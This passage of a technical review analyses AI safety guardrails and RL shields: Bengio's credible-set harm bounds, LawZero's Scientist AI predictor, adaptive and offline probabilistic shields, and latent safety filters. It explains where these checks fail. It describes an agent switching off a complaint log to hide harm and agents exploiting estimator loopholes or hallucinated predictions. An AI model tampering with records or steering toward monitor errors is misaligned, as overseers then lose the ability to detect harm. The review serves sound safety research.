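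The bandit exploded and ended the episode if a reward exceeded a threshold. The researchers set this threshold at the average reward one would expect from the best of the ten arms. This made the most profitable arms the most dangerous, which was meant to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. The agent preferred arms with higher expected rewards but chose with some randomness. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails: the average, the most-cautious rule, the credible-set rule, and a "cheating" guardrail that knew the true theory.

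The cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions when the limit on the harm probability was low, but many when it was 0.10. Even with accurate estimates, this is expected, because 25 actions that each have a 10 per cent chance of an explosion have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one. The average rule allowed no explosions at low limits and frequent ones at higher limits, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

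The credible-set rule's results depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the bandit often exploded. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but at a limit of 0.10 the reward lost to early explosions began to exceed the reward gained from the risk. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the average rule, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. The most-cautious rule, whose assumptions this game violates, was about as strict as the credible-set rule with a low α.

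The guarantee applies only when α is very small. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 90 per cent guarantee requires α to be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001. At that setting, all 1,024 theories are in the credible set when an episode starts, and an arm passes only if it is safe under all of them. The worst theory for an arm is one in which all its features add to the reward. The explosion threshold is about 4.1, so with a limit of 0.10, an arm passes only if at most two of its ten features are 1. In about 57 per cent of episodes, no arm meets this condition and the episode ends before the agent acts, compared with about 1 per cent under the average rule. All the posteriors are equal at first, so the most-cautious rule also starts with the worst theory for each arm, which helps explain why it was so strict.

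A larger α causes the opposite problem. With α at 0.10 and equal posteriors, only ten of the 1,024 theories can pass the credible-set test. Since all the theories are tied, the guardrail begins by checking an arbitrary ten.

The researchers also measured how often the credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability when an agent chose arms at random. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually produced an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, so a designer who looked only at that rate would miss the underestimates on the more dangerous arms, where they matter most.

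The test favoured the average rule because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the guardrail used as its prior. When the prior is right, the average is accurate over many episodes, so about 7 per cent of the actions it gives a 7 per cent chance of exploding do explode. The credible-set rule is meant for situations where there is only one world, and accuracy averaged over imagined worlds is little reassurance. The experiment shows the drawbacks of that protection, but doesn't test how well each rule works when the prior is wrong.

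### When no theory is true

All the bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise. A coin is fair, but the only two theories available give it equal biases in opposite directions, say a 70 per cent chance of heads and a 30 per cent chance. Each head then multiplies the ratio of the first theory's posterior to the second's by 7/3, and each tail divides it by 7/3. The posterior keeps swinging forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

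After 100 tosses of a fair coin, there is an 18 per cent chance that tails lead by at least ten. When they do, the posterior odds favour the theory that heads has a 30 per cent chance by more than 4,700 to 1. If heads means harm, the average rule, the most-cautious rule and the credible-set rule with α at 0.001 then all estimate the probability of harm at about 0.30 instead of the true 0.50, and more data wouldn't reliably correct the error.

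Bengio and colleagues point out that, for independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. That gives some reassurance about how well those theories predict the data, but the theory that best predicts ordinary events may be badly wrong about a rare harm.

The note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the condition makes the guarantee circular. To know that one of the theories is true, someone would have to verify that the system's model of the world is adequate in every respect relevant to harm, which is close to the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The note accepts that the theorems are correct and that the paper states the condition openly.

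A later paper from Bengio's group, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), allows theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, with a prior that strongly favors short descriptions. Every known scientific model can be written this way, so it is reasonable to expect the truth to be among the theories. This weakens the charge of circularity, because a designer can argue for a broad language without first checking a particular model of the world.

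But a broad set of theories makes the credible-set guarantee almost useless in practice. If the prior halves with every additional bit, a theory that takes 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) to write down has a prior of roughly 1 in 10³⁰¹. For a 90 per cent guarantee, α has to be ten times smaller still. The credible set would then contain practically every theory that the data haven't strictly ruled out, including many in which a harmless action is catastrophic, so the guardrail could hardly allow anything. Starting with a narrower set of theories risks leaving out the true one.

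### Caution without a limit

The theorems limit how far a guardrail can underestimate harm but not how far it can overestimate it, so a guardrail that rejected every action would satisfy them. Bengio and colleagues list overestimation as an open problem and note that some simple theories may wrongly predict harm no matter how much data the system has.

For example, suppose one theory matches the true theory except that it predicts that deleting the file "temp" destroys the whole disk. As long as nobody deletes that file, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes. If the true theory starts with a prior of 0.10 and the disk theory with 0.01, and all other theories are eventually ruled out, their posteriors end at about 0.91 and 0.09. With α at 0.001, the disk theory stays in the credible set, so the guardrail keeps blocking the deletion that would refute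 it. The theorem for independent data excludes this case by requiring all theories to predict different data.

Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. If the mentor deletes the file and nothing happens, the disk theory loses its weight at once. But the mentor can only rule out dangers in situations like those demonstrated, and somebody has to know that the demonstration is safe.

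### When harm is misrecorded

A guardrail that learns from records of harm can also learn the wrong concept. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which H = 1 means that harm has occurred with one in which H = 1 means that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories predict the same data. The ratio of their posteriors therefore stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however many accurate records are added.

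The difference matters when an agent can interfere with the records. Suppose the actual-harm theory has a posterior of 0.05 and the recorded-harm theory has 0.95. The agent proposes to switch off the log of user complaints. The probability of harm is 0.90 under the actual-harm theory and zero under the recorded-harm theory, since nothing would be recorded. The average is 0.045, so the average rule allows the action at a limit of 0.10, but the credible-set rule with α at 0.04 rejects it.

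Bengio and colleagues propose this defence. For a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the credible set until the records first fail. If tampering counts as harmful under the actual-harm theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

A guardrail that misses the first attempt to turn off the log may not get another chance, because later harm won't appear in the data. If the actual-harm theory gave a 90 per cent chance that a harm would be recorded, a single unrecorded harm cuts its posterior from 0.05 to about 0.005 and puts the theory outside the credible set. The theorem can't prevent this, because it protects the theory that generates the data, and the data now come from the faulty records. The defence also assumes that the records were accurate from the start, because a harm that has never been recorded already counts against the actual-harm theory.

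### Approximating the posterior

The most immediate objection is that the oracle doesn't exist. Bengio and colleagues could calculate the posterior for 1,024 theories, but not for every explanation of what an agent's action might do. They propose *amortized inference*, which trains a neural network in advance to estimate posterior probabilities so that it can answer quickly at runtime. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) that such estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power and no additional data. If so, safety could improve as AI systems become more powerful. But convergence with unlimited computing power doesn't determine how large the error is with any particular amount.

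Researchers have since approximated posteriors over theories written as text or code. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) describes a method that draws hypotheses in plain language from a language model, weights them by how well they predict known answers, and averages their predictions. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a similar method in which the hypotheses are computer programs, though its theoretical guarantees apply to the exact posterior rather than the approximation. A third method samples formal statistical models from a language model. Its implementation replaces the correct weights with a bound because they are too hard to compute, as *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) explains.

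These methods suit the average rule much better than the credible-set rule. A moderate number of samples is enough to estimate an average, but a credible set has to include theories that are rarely sampled. Even with exact sampling from the posterior, 20 samples would miss the billing theory, which has a posterior probability of 0.05, about 36 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of finding a theory with a posterior probability of 0.0001 would require about 30,000 samples. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and suggest searching directly for plausible theories that predict harm.

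The guarantee also depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which determines how small α must be. The method in *Verbalized Particle Posterior* can sample from its prior but can't calculate the prior probability of a particular hypothesis. A designer using such a prior couldn't work out the right α even if they knew the true theory.

### The 2026 safety case

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the more recent plan of LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads. LawZero wants to use a predictor called Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI systems and block the harmful ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the full plan. A neural network would learn to estimate the posterior probability that a statement is true, using data that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Training would never reward the network for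 the effects of its answers on the world, so that it would have no reason to manipulate anyone.

The guardrail in this plan uses the average rule. It compares the estimated probability of harm if the system releases an output with the probability if it withholds the output, and withholds when

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ threshold

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). In the deletion example, leaving the folder alone carries a 0.01 risk of harm, and deleting it carries an average risk of 0.072, which increases the log-odds of harm by about 2.0. The old limit of 0.10 is equivalent to a threshold of about 2.4, so the guardrail would still allow the deletion. Under the billing theory alone, the increase would be 6.8.

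Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply to this kind of concern that a dangerous interpretation raises the average by itself, and that designers should set the threshold conservatively. A threshold below 2.0 would block the deletion. It would also block every action with a well-understood risk of 7.2 per cent, because such a risk and a 5 per cent chance that disaster is almost certain can give the same average.

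Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training produces a predictor which systematically understates harm. It limits the probability of this to the product of two quantities:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper groups untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior overall, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls this figure illustrative. Errors in a neural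 network are rarely independent, and a single misunderstanding of what harms people could produce all 10,000. Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than by which theory is true. If the billing theory is true but has a posterior of 0.05, a predictor that reports 0.072 still meets the theorem's requirement. The paper acknowledges that its theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. The 2024 bounds address that question, but the new guardrail doesn't use them.

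The safety case is a mathematical argument and reports no measured results for a working guardrail. It specifies requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves efficient approximation of the posterior to future work. LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

Approximation errors matter more when an agent can search for them. The 2024 paper raised the question of how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. The 2026 paper shows that, if training converges as assumed, the predictor will be confident without good reason on a shrinking share of the questions it receives. But an agent can steer towards the rare errors that remain, as the Road Runner agent did. The safety case does not cover deliberately misleading questions.

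## A shield recomputed while the agent learns

In a small, finite world, a designer often knows which states an action can lead to but not how likely each one is. The rival theories about what the action might do then differ only in these probabilities. For example, a designer may know that a robot on an icy floor will either move as intended or slip sideways, but not how often it slips. Each attempt provides a little evidence, so a shield that starts with almost no knowledge can improve while the agent learns. Brorholt and colleagues tested this idea in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026).

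The agent learns by *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. The software counts how often each action leads to each next state. Every 1,000 episodes, by default, it uses these counts to estimate every transition probability, usually as an interval. A *model checker*, a program that calculates the probability of reaching given states, then works out the risk of each action, and a new shield replaces the old one. The designer still has to supply the failure set and the list of possible transitions.

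### The blocking rule

The shield allows an action if its risk over the next h steps is at most θ, as in earlier probabilistic shields. If no action meets this limit, it allows every action whose risk is within κ of the lowest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* allowed only the safest action in that case. By default, θ is 0.05, κ is 0.01 and h is 100.

With intervals, an action no longer has a single risk. Suppose a robot considers walking along an icy ledge, and its past attempts support these estimates:

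| Outcome | Probability of the outcome | Chance of a fall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the path | 60–85% | 0 |
| Slides to the edge | 10–30% | 50% |
| Falls at once | 5–20% | 100% |

A *robust* shield uses the worst probabilities the intervals permit. Here those are 20 per cent for an immediate fall and 20 per cent for a slide to the edge, so the risk is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 30 per cent. The slide can't reach its maximum of 30 per cent as well, because the robot stays on the path at least 60 per cent of the time and the three probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. An *optimistic* shield uses the best case, a 5 per cent chance of a fall and a 10 per cent chance of a slide, so the risk is 10 per cent. If the limit is 20 per cent, the robust shield blocks the ledge and the optimistic one allows it. The model checker repeats this calculation for every state and action, working backwards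 from the failure states.

The robust reading works like the guardrail's credible-set rule, which blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. Here the plausible theories are all the combinations of probabilities inside the intervals.

### Three ways to turn counts into estimates

Brorholt and colleagues compare three estimators. The simplest, the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate, gives a single probability for each transition. It adds some imaginary observations to the real counts, so that a few lucky attempts don't make an action look perfectly safe, and then takes the most probable value.

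The second estimator has a statistical guarantee. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the same inequality, and give the margin on each side of the estimate as

η = √( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n )

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state, and δ is the permitted probability that the interval does not contain the true value. Guarantees of this kind are called *probably approximately correct* (PAC).

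Suppose an action has led to a violation, such as a slip, in 2 per cent of attempts, and the limit is 5 per cent. A robust shield can allow the action once the margin is below 3 percentage points. With δ at 0.001, ln(2/δ) is about 7.6, so n has to be at least 7.6 ÷ (2 × 0.03²), or about 4,200 attempts at one action in one state. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many attempts.

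A guarantee for the whole model requires even more visits, because the permitted chance of error has to cover every transition. A world with 400 states, four actions and two outcomes per action has 3,200 uncertain transitions. To keep the chance of any error below 10 per cent, each interval needs a δ of about 0.00003, and the example then needs about 6,100 visits instead of 4,200.

Many of these visits are needed only because Hoeffding's inequality treats a rare event as if it varied as much as a coin toss. A sharper bound that uses the low slip rate would need only about 630 visits at a δ of 0.001. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals are possible and say they chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity.

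The third estimator, *linearly updating intervals* (LUI), starts with a wide interval and moves both ends towards the observed frequency. By default, each end of the initial interval counts as much as ten earlier visits, or five if the data contradict the interval. The table compares the three estimators when 2 per cent of attempts lead to a slip. It assumes nine imaginary observations of each outcome for the MAP estimate, an initial interval of practically 0 to 100 per cent for LUI, and a δ of 0.001 for PAC.

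| Visits | MAP | LUI | PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3% | 1.8–10.9% | 0–21.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 2.0–3.0% | 0–8.2% |
| 5,000 | 2.2% | 2.0–2.2% | 0–4.8% |

With LUI, the upper end falls below 5 per cent after about 320 visits. This speed makes the method practical, and Brorholt and colleagues use it by default. But it gives no guarantee from a finite amount of data. In the table, the LUI interval shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of visits, while random error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number. After 5,000 visits, the upper end is 0.2 percentage points above the observed rate, or about one standard error, so it wouldn't be unusual for the true rate to lie above the interval. A robust shield built on these intervals protects only against the worst case within them, and they may not contain the true rate.

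All three estimators need to know which transitions are possible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a version that learns this too, provided the designer can name a minimum probability that applies to every possible transition. If the minimum is 1 per cent, a particular transition has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of going unseen in 688 attempts. The method can't protect against an outcome rarer than the minimum, such as a floor that gives way once in 10,000 steps.

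### Blocked actions produce no data

Brorholt and colleagues found that, even after many episodes, the estimates may not converge on the true probabilities, and the shield may not converge on the best possible one. This can happen because the agent learns about an action by taking it, and the shield decides which actions the agent can take.

Suppose a robot has crossed one bridge many times and estimates that 28 to 32 per cent of crossings fail. It has never tried a second bridge, so the interval for that one runs from nearly 0 to 100 per cent. A robust shield blocks both, and its output doesn't distinguish a bridge shown to be dangerous from an untried one. If the second bridge is safe, the robot will never find out, however long it trains. In the same way, the guardrail never ruled out the theory that deleting the file "temp" destroys the disk, because it blocked the deletion that would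 have tested it.

At the start, the fallback rule should soften this problem. If every action in a state has an estimated risk near 100 per cent, they are all within κ of the lowest estimate, so the shield allows almost all of them and the agent can explore freely, but with little protection. The shield starts to confine the agent after the first updates, when the few paths the agent happened to take begin to look much safer than everything around them.

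Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent sometimes ignore the shield. Q-learning agents usually take a random action in a small share of steps, here 5 per cent, to discover something better. A shielded agent would normally pick this action from those the shield allows, but in the new method it picks from all actions. When the researchers limited random choices to the allowed actions, the agent stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in two the agent missed more promising routes.

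This remedy makes training less safe. An episode of 100 steps contains five random steps on average, and fewer than 1 per cent of such episodes contain none. Suppose ten of the steps are next to a hole, and one of the four available actions leads into it. The random steps alone then cause a fall in about 12 per cent of episodes, or roughly 1,200 falls in 10,000 episodes. Brorholt and colleagues intend the method for systems that have no simulator to practise in, so these would be real falls. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a violation does. It clearly wouldn't be acceptable for the catastrophes that human overseers vetoed in the Atari experiments.

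Another solution is to be optimistic about untried actions. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) also rebuild a shield during training, and they deliberately allow every action the agent hasn't tried before. Their method needs no list of possible transitions because it infers a finite model from the agent's history, merging situations that seem to have the same consequences. If turning left in one corridor led to a crash, the shield can block a left turn in a similar corridor before the agent tries it there. The standard merging algorithm treats two situations as alike unless an example contradicts it, so with little data it often labelled safe actions as unsafe. Waga and colleagues therefore require a long matching example before merging. In their experiments, the shield significantly reduced the number of violations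 during training and often led to a better final controller.

An optimistic shield reacts only after the agent has failed several times. If an action causes a violation 30 per cent of the time and the limit is 5 per cent, an optimistic shield with the PAC intervals above would block it only after about 61 attempts, including about 18 violations. The same could happen in every other state with a similar danger, unless the shield generalises as Waga's does. Brorholt and colleagues suggest combining the two readings by starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter, but they haven't tested this.

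### Results in five simulated environments

Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments.

- In *aircraft*, the agent has to keep a vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In *antlion*, an ant has to get around a stationary predator and may slip towards it, more often the closer it is.
- In *sinkholes*, there are several goals with different rewards, separated by holes.
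- In *crossroads*, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more profitable one with a risk of slipping, and then follows its choice for 100 steps.
- In *gravity*, the agent collects rewards at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are more dangerous.

They compared the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent that received a penalty for each violation, and with a shield that knew the true probabilities. After training, they measured the reward over 1,000 episodes and used a model checker to calculate the probability that the final policy would produce an unsafe episode.

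The penalty often wasn't enough. In crossroads, the agent without a shield took the profitable road and earned 9.57, with a violation in 40.1 per cent of episodes. The default adaptive shield kept it on the safe road, where it earned 5.12 and had no violations. The gravity results show the whole range from recklessness to paralysis:

| Gravity | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
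| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Robust shield with LUI intervals | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Robust shield with PAC intervals | −2.56 | 0.0% |

The shield with LUI intervals was about as safe as the one that knew the true probabilities, but its agent collected less than half as much reward because the shield didn't know them. The PAC shield prevented every violation, but its agent's total reward was negative because it collected too little to offset the small penalty for each step. The shield's intervals sometimes stayed too wide for any action to meet the limit.

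During training, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as the shield with the true probabilities in most environments, even though its model wasn't accurate everywhere. The average error of the estimates fell most at the first update, after 1,000 episodes, and changed little afterwards, because the agent kept visiting the same states and learned almost nothing about the rest. In maps of the antlion runs, agents behind either kind of robust interval shield reached the goal along a few narrow paths, while agents with no shield, or with a shield that used the true probabilities, moved around much more freely. With the MAP estimator, the agent hardly ever left the area where it started.

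### Why the robust shield wasn't always safer

In the aircraft environment, the robust shields, which assume the worst, led to less safe final policies than one of the shields that didn't, the opposite of what one would expect. The final policies behind the robust shields had unsafe episodes 8.2 per cent of the time with PAC intervals and 8.3 per cent with LUI, compared with 5.2 per cent for the other shield.

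Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the route that the agent happens to find first. Suppose this first route has a true risk of 8 per cent and, after many flights, a robust estimate of 9 per cent. A better route has a true risk of 2 per cent, but the agent has hardly tried it, so its robust estimate is 60 per cent. Neither estimate meets the 5 per cent limit, so the fallback rule allows only actions within one percentage point of the lowest estimate, which keeps the agent on the worse route. An optimistic shield might estimate the two risks at 7 and 0 per cent, which would send the agent to the better route and let it learn that this route is safer.

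The two robust shields also show that θ doesn't cap the risk of the final policy, since both exceeded the 5 per cent limit. They did so mainly because the shield had to use its fallback so often in this environment. The other aircraft moves at random, and learning its behaviour takes more data than learning the position of a hole.

### How often to update and how far to look ahead

Each update changes the environment the agent learns in, because the shield may block actions that used to work. In antlion, sinkholes and gravity, the reward fell after the first update and recovered as the policy adapted. Updates also take up the largest share of the computation. The table gives the reward and the percentage of unsafe episodes for different intervals between updates.

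| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9 | 14.99 / 10.5 | 14.89 / 8.3 | 14.81 / 7.8 | 14.72 / 7.0 |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7 | −10.46 / 11.0 | 5.27 / 4.5 | 6.17 / 3.7 | 6.06 / 4.0 |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4 | 84.78 / 4.1 | 57.05 / 3.6 | 54.40 / 3.6 | 57.93 / 3.6 |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0.0 | 2.95 / 1.9 | 8.27 / 3.9 | 11.02 / 3.5 | 12.92 / 8.2 |

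No update interval was best in every environment. Frequent updates sharply reduced the reward in antlion, raised it in sinkholes, and made the final policy less safe in aircraft. In crossroads, the interval made no difference. The missing-data trap probably explains the bad results in antlion and aircraft. An early update relies on fewer observations, so it commits the agent to a route before the agent has seen many alternatives.

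The horizon h had a larger effect on safety:

| Steps ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1 | 24.61 / 47.1 |
| 25 | 9.57 / 40.1 | 22.16 / 21.5 |
| 50 | 9.57 / 40.1 | 19.36 / 13.2 |
| 75 | 9.57 / 40.1 | 13.55 / 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.12 / 0.0 | 8.27 / 4.0 |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0.0 | 1.24 / 1.5 |

(The paper gives 3.9 per cent for gravity's default setting in one comparison and 4.0 in another.)

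In crossroads, a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield. The only decision that matters comes at the start, when the danger is too far away for the shield to detect. By the time the shield can foresee a violation, the agent has no other road to take, so the fallback lets it continue. A designer who tried horizons of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 75 steps would have seen identical results and might have concluded that the horizon didn't matter.

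In gravity, safety improved gradually and reward fell as it did. Part of the reason is that a fixed limit becomes stricter as the horizon grows. A risk of 5 per cent over 6 steps allows an average of about 0.85 per cent per step, while the same risk over 200 steps allows only about 0.026 per cent. The horizon and the limit therefore have to be chosen together, because lengthening the horizon without changing the limit can make the shield block nearly every useful action.

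### A shield from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the agent can't experiment, and the only data are records of an existing controller. Galesloot and colleagues build a shield from such records. They calculate PAC intervals with a total error probability of 10 per cent and assume the worst case within them. The shield allows an action only if, under that assumption, the chance of failing before reaching a target state is below the limit. They prove that, with at least 90 per cent probability, every allowed action meets the limit. As with other probabilistic shields, the limit applies to each decision rather than to a whole run.

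The proof requires every state to have at least one action that meets the limit under the robust reading. When a state has none, the shield uses the κ rule, and the guarantee no longer covers the actions it allows. This may happen often in large problems. Galesloot and colleagues' largest test, a simplified Pacman maze with two randomly moving ghosts, has 118,000 states and four actions. For a margin of one percentage point on every transition, Hoeffding's inequality would require more than 80,000 visits to every action in every state. Since the limit in this test was 1 per cent, the shield probably used the κ rule often.

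The shield restricts how a new policy is calculated, before deployment. The underlying algorithm improves on the existing controller only where the dataset contains enough examples of an action, and otherwise copies the controller. Copying is reasonable if the controller is safe, but the controllers in these tests chose actions at random at least half the time. The shield therefore also removes the controller's unsafe actions and divides their probability equally among the remaining ones.

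Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. The shield helped most when data were scarce, and with large datasets policies performed about equally well with or without it. In Pacman, at every dataset size, the average of the worst ten runs with the shield was better than the average of all runs without it. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes, small datasets produced policies that stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal.

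More data sometimes made the shielded controller worse. Suppose an action has a true risk of 15 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. With a small dataset, the robust estimate might be 40 per cent, so the shield blocks the action. With a large dataset, the estimate might be 16 per cent, so the shield allows the action and the partly random controller starts taking it again. The wide intervals from small datasets had made up for a limit that was too loose. Galesloot and colleagues used one limit for all dataset sizes and note that it is hard to find one that suits both small and large datasets.

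A fixed dataset also makes the missing-data trap permanent. If the old controller never took an action, the robust shield has no evidence that the action is safe, and the agent takes no random steps that could provide it.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also learns the model and builds the shield before training starts, but it draws the samples from a simulator. The software can therefore test dangerous actions without harming anyone, though the shield's reliability depends on the simulator's accuracy.

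### Certifying each new shield

A shield that grows during training raises another statistical problem, because the same data are used to choose a new safe region and to test it. If an algorithm tests 100 unsafe regions, and each test independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing its region by mistake, the chance that at least one region passes is more than 99 per cent. An algorithm that searches for a region that passes will tend to find one of these unsafe regions.

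*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) solves this with two independent datasets. The method uses the first, called the grow data, to propose a larger safe set, and the second to test that set once. If the set passes, it becomes the new safe set, and the shield also takes its list of allowed actions from the second dataset. With a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent, some choice of actions will keep the system inside a set that passes, with high probability, over the chosen number of steps.

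Counting visits doesn't work when states are continuous, because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same one. Hashimoto and colleagues instead assume a linear model, in which the probability of any outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. An observation in one state then also provides information about states with similar features. The algorithm starts with the set of all permitted states. For each action, it estimates the probability of staying in the set and subtracts a margin, which is larger where there is little data on that combination of features. It removes the states in which no action has a high enough estimate, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. The weakness is that the features must be right, since no amount of data would reveal an effect they can't express.

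The method also needs an initial safe set, and actions that keep the system inside it, before training begins. The adaptive shield could start without such a set only because it allowed violations.

To keep the datasets independent, the policy that collects the test data has to be fixed in advance and can't respond to the latest shield. Those runs therefore don't benefit from what the shield has learned since. Someone also has to collect data in a new region before it can be certified, so the missing-data problem moves from the agent's training to the certification runs.

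Repeated updates also weaken the guarantee. Each one needs fresh test data, and the chances of a mistake add up, so after ten updates at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one wrongly passed could be as high as 50 per cent. Hashimoto and colleagues leave a more precise analysis to future work. Their algorithm can reject any new safe set that doesn't contain the old one, which prevents random noise from shrinking the set. But this option would also keep a region that was wrongly included, even after later data had revealed the error.

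They tested the method on a version of MountainCar, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The car had to stay within position and speed limits. They trained each of two learning algorithms 30 times with the shield and 30 times without it.

| Learning algorithm | Runs without any violation | Runs that reached the goal |
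|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN, with the shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA, with the shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

DQN uses a neural network to estimate future reward, while this version of SARSA uses a weighted sum of features. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shield held SARSA back because the car needs to make large swings to reach the top, and the shield restricts such movements near the edge of the safe set. The experiment doesn't test the certified confidence level, because the researchers set the margin with a parameter they tuned separately from the theory. Even 30 safe runs out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent per run.

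## A camera-based robot filter that avoids what its model cannot predict

The shields in the previous section learned by counting visits to a limited number of states. Counting does not suit a robot that sees through cameras, because it almost never receives the same image twice and the possible states of an object such as an open bag of sweets cannot be listed. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a *latent safety filter* for such cases. In the hardware test, a robot arm has to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. A spill is easy to recognise in an image, but it is much harder to write down which movements of the bag will cause one. The filter uses data to learn both what a spill looks like and which movements lead to it.

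### A filter inside a world model

A *world model* is a neural network that has an encoder and a dynamics model. The encoder compresses the current camera images into a *latent state* z, a list of typically several hundred numbers or more. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. Both learn from recordings of the robot, including random movements and failures.

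People label the recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns from these labels to give each latent state a *margin* ℓ(z), which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if it looks like a failure. The classifier therefore describes only the failure set. To find the unsafe set, an algorithm works backwards from failure (*reachability analysis*) and computes a safety value. Leaving out a discount factor, the value is

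V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

This is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it always takes the safest action from now on. Suppose the robot has just jerked the bag upwards. Nothing has spilled yet, so the margin is 0.6. But every available action leads to a spill, and the best one leads to a state with a value of −0.3. The present state therefore also has a value of −0.3 and is in the unsafe set, even though the image looks fine.

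The latent state has too many dimensions for an exact calculation, so a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates the value using simulated experience from the world model. It also learns a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value. This training doesn't require spilling any more sweets, but the original recordings must include some spills.

At runtime, the filter predicts the latent state z′ that the proposed action would lead to. If V(z′) is above a small threshold δ, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback policy's action. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter cut safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. They also point out that even a perfectly computed value would assure safety only in the world as the model represents it.

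### How a hallucinated future passes the filter

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a failure in a simulation where a car must avoid a circle and a rectangle. The recordings never show the car entering the rectangle. When the world model has to predict what happens there, it predicts that the car jumps to a safe place somewhere else. Researchers call an invented prediction like this a *hallucination*. The classifier correctly judges the predicted state to be safe, but it doesn't check the predicted transition, which is where the error lies.

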